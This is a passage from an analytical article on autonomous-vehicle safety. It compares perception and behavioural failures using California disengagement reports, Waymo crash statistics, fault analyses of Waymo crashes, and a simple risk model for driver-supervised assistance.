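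The chosen settings largely explain that result. In the combined runs, no accident can happen while a hazard is overlooked, and the car nearly always recovers once it detects the hazard. In the perception-only runs, overlooked hazards very rarely lead to serious accidents. In the recordings, a car driving fast between intersections meets a hazard about 170 times an hour. Even if it spent only a tenth of its time driving that way, it would meet about 155,000 hazards in 9,100 hours and overlook about 155 of them. A 0.1% chance of a serious accident over those hours means that at most about one overlooked hazard in 155,000 leads to one.

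If 1% of those overlooked hazards led to a crash, the car would have one or two crashes in the same period, and perception failures would cause far more of the risk than behavioural failures. The true percentage is hard to judge. Most hazards in the model are ordinary moments when traffic ahead slows, and many resolve on their own. But the model includes only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, for whom a brief failure to detect them may be most dangerous.

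Popov and colleagues present the model as a way to find which quantities developers most need to measure, and it works well for that. For example, a given rate of perception failure in the model caused serious accidents more often between intersections than at them, but minor accidents more often at intersections. The model is weak evidence that behavioural failures cause more of the risk than perception failures in real cars.

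### Why test drivers took over

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, with a short description of each cause. In its first filing, covering September 2014 to November 2015, Google attributed 119 of 341 disengagements to a "perception discrepancy", 55 to an unwanted manoeuvre and eight to a wrong prediction of what others would do. By 2017, when the company was called Waymo, unwanted manoeuvres were the largest group, with 19 of 63 disengagements, followed by perception with 16, according to The Robot Report.

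The most recent detailed breakdown of disengagements for the whole industry is the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024). It sorts nearly 15,000 disengagements from 2022 and 2023, and summarises an earlier study of 5,731 from 2014 to 2018.

| Disengagements | Perception | Prediction | Planning or unwanted manoeuvre | Other |
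|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–15 | 35% | 2% | 16% | 47% |
| Waymo, 2017 | 25% | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Industry, 2014–18 | 21% | Not separate | 35% | 45% |
| Industry, 2022 | 21% | 19% | 29% | 32% |
| Industry, 2023 | 13% | 31% | 8% | 48% |

"Other" includes hardware faults, software faults, control errors and errors in the car's estimate of its own position. In 2022 and 2023 combined, prediction and planning accounted for 45% of disengagements with a known cause, and perception for 17%. At first sight, this strongly supports the behavioural view.

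However, most of the difference comes from Apple, which has since abandoned its car project. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The shares that Khan and colleagues give for each company imply that it filed about 97% of the reports attributed to prediction. Without Apple's reports, prediction and planning together fall to about 15% of reports, while perception makes up roughly a fifth. Another company, aiMotive, filed most of those perception reports.

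Companies also reuse wording. The reports for the two years contain only 542 distinct descriptions, so the way a researcher classifies one stock phrase can shift hundreds of reports from one category to another. In 2023 prediction was the largest category by number of reports, but control was the largest by number of distinct descriptions, because a new entrant, Bosch, wrote almost half of them.

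The categories differ from study to study. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used software to group the 2023 reports and put more than half of them in a cluster described as decisions that deviated from safe behaviour. That cluster also contained perception problems, hardware faults and incorrect maps. Khan and colleagues attributed 39% of the same year's reports to prediction and planning.

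Companies also use different terms for similar errors. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* notes that several companies wrote "perception discrepancy" when the car failed to detect an object correctly, while Valeo called a similar error "false detection of object". Toyota Research Institute wrote that the safety driver had disengaged the system proactively in almost all cases, which leaves the cause unknown.

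The causes of disengagements are also hard to compare from year to year because where companies test has changed. City streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements with a recorded location in 2022 but only 24% in 2023, when many more happened on highways and interstates. Cars meet fewer pedestrians and junctions on highways, so the mix of causes would probably have changed even if the software had not.

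Companies also differ in which takeovers they report. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some of them only out of caution. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have followed. Its filings are closer to a list of dangerous failures than the filings of a company that reports every takeover. In Khan and colleagues' coding, perception accounted for 45% of Waymo's reports in 2022 and 25% in 2023, and control for just over half in both years. These shares are based on only 163 reports in 2022 and 212 in 2023, and "control" includes manoeuvre problems that could have started in planning.

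Later filings do not settle the question. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Companies do not have to report disengagements from commercial driverless service, and the department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog calculates that the developer Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, but the totals do not show whether its software got worse or its tests got harder.

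California has since changed what it collects under new rules that took effect in April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the rules cover system failures, stuck cars and hard braking during tests. Collision reporting began at once, but monthly reporting was set to begin in late August, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September. Operators of commercial driverless fleets report collisions, miles and stuck cars, but not hard braking. The new data should be more consistent, but researchers cannot combine them with the old series. Records of hard braking also do not show whether the car braked for a real pedestrian or for one it had falsely detected.

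Even perfect disengagement data would contain neither *q*₁ nor *q*₀, because a safety driver's takeover usually prevents the crash. A driver is also more likely to notice a car that hesitates at a junction than one that briefly fails to detect a cyclist it would have passed safely anyway.

### Waymo's crash record

Crash statistics measure harm more directly. Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, excluding freeways. It counted every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

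| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have been expected to have about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

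The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raised the injury crash count to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes its list of crashes so others can check the count. The independent IIHS study of about 50 million of those miles found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

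The two comparisons differ more when broken down by city. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, a smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. Both can be right, because the studies counted different crashes over different periods. But a single percentage for the whole fleet is less precise than it looks.

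The types of crash give a little information about causes:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271 million miles, or about one per 39 million miles. There would probably have been more if the software often missed people until it was too late. The seven include crashes from all causes, so misses caused at most that many. This does not show that misses are rare, because most may occur when nobody is in the car's path, and pedestrians can get out of the way.

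The ceiling also applies to behavioural failures. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where interaction is hardest, against 404 expected. Both kinds of failure therefore seem to cause few injuries on city streets, and we cannot tell from the record which causes fewer. Nearly half of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and in most of these the other driver probably ran into the Waymo.

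### Crashes that other people start

Waymo publishes no information on fault, which it considers a legal question, so the newsletter Understanding AI read the company's reports to NHTSA on every driverless crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covers 45 crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025. Other road users were mostly or wholly at fault in 37 of them. Four did not involve driving mistakes. In three of these, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter, and in the other, a wheel came off a car. The Waymo may have contributed to the remaining four crashes.

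Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the next 78 crashes, up to mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24, someone hit the Waymo from another direction, and in two, nobody hit it. Fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

Some crashes in the larger groups also involved questionable driving by the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI also describes a crash in a no-stopping zone and two in which the Waymo may have stopped for no good reason.

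Adding these four to the eight unclear cases gives 12 crashes out of 123 in which the car's driving arguably contributed. A rough classification looks like this:

| What the Waymo did | Crashes | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or waited in an awkward place | 6 | Behavioural |
| Passed a school queue at 17 mph and hit a child | 1 | Behavioural |
| Braked hard for a cat or a dog | 2 | Unclear; earlier detection might have allowed gentler braking |
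| Stopped for no confirmed reason | 2 | Possibly perception |
| Ran over the foot of a passenger who got out while it was moving | 1 | Unclear |

Waymo wrote of one of the two unexplained stops that the car had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. If there was none, the detection was a perception failure. The other report includes no reason for the stop.

Behaviour therefore accounts for at least seven of the 12 crashes and perception for at most five. This supports the behavioural view, but the numbers are small and based on Waymo's own short descriptions.

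About 107 of the 123 crashes, or 87%, belong to a third category, in which someone else started the crash and the Waymo made no apparent error. Because this category is so large, the share of crashes attributed to behavioural failures depends heavily on whether it is included in the total. Behavioural failures make up 58% of the crashes to which the car's driving may have contributed, but only 6% of all the serious crashes.

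The third category is not specific to Waymo. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 970 collision reports that companies filed in California between 2014 and March 2026. In 27% of the reports, another vehicle hit a stopped self-driving car from behind.

Such crashes still count towards the remaining risk. A planner might prevent some of them by braking more gently or choosing a better place to drop off a passenger, but it can do little about a driver who runs into the back of the car while it is stopped at a red light. Even with perfect perception and planning, some of these crashes would still happen for as long as people drive on the same roads.

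They can also be severe. In one of the 48 crashes from behind, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. Frequency and harm also differ for crashes involving passengers' doors, which made up only three of the 45 earlier crashes but two of the seven that caused significant injuries.

### Cars with a driver on watch

The balance could be different for driver assistance that relies on cameras. Having fewer kinds of sensor could raise *p*, and a person may correct the system's mistakes. If *d*₁ is the chance that the driver fails to prevent a crash after a perception failure, and *d*₀ the same chance after a behavioural one, then:

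crashes per hazard = *p* × *q*₁ × *d*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀ × *d*₀

Suppose that perception fails ten times as often as in the first example, so that *p* is 0.001, and the other values stay the same. With nobody watching, a million hazards would lead to 500 crashes after perception failures and about 100 after behavioural ones. What happens with a driver depends on which mistakes the driver catches:

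| Driver fails to prevent | Crashes after perception failures | Behavioural crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 of both kinds | 50 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 after perception failures, 1 in 50 behavioural | 50 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 after perception failures, 1 in 10 behavioural | 5 | 10 |

The second row might apply in glare or dust, which can hide the vehicle ahead from the driver as well as the cameras. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility concerns such conditions. The third row might apply on a clear day. An attentive driver can then easily see a stopped lorry that the software has missed, but has less warning if the car suddenly pulls out at a red light.

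Drivers' attention also varies over time. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such a system wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A more reliable system could make this worse, since a driver who hasn't had to step in for months may be slow to do so. In that case *d*₁ and *d*₀ would rise as *p* and *q*₀ fell.

In driverless fleets that use cameras, lidar and radar, such as Waymo's, the few serious crashes that involve the car's own driving tend to come from behavioural failures rather than perception failures. In camera-based driver assistance, perception failures may well account for the larger share of risk in poor visibility, but there are no comparable figures for driving as a whole. Tesla removes the description of what happened from the crash reports it files with NHTSA, according to Understanding AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether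 even its robotaxi crashes were caused by perception failures, behavioural failures or other people.
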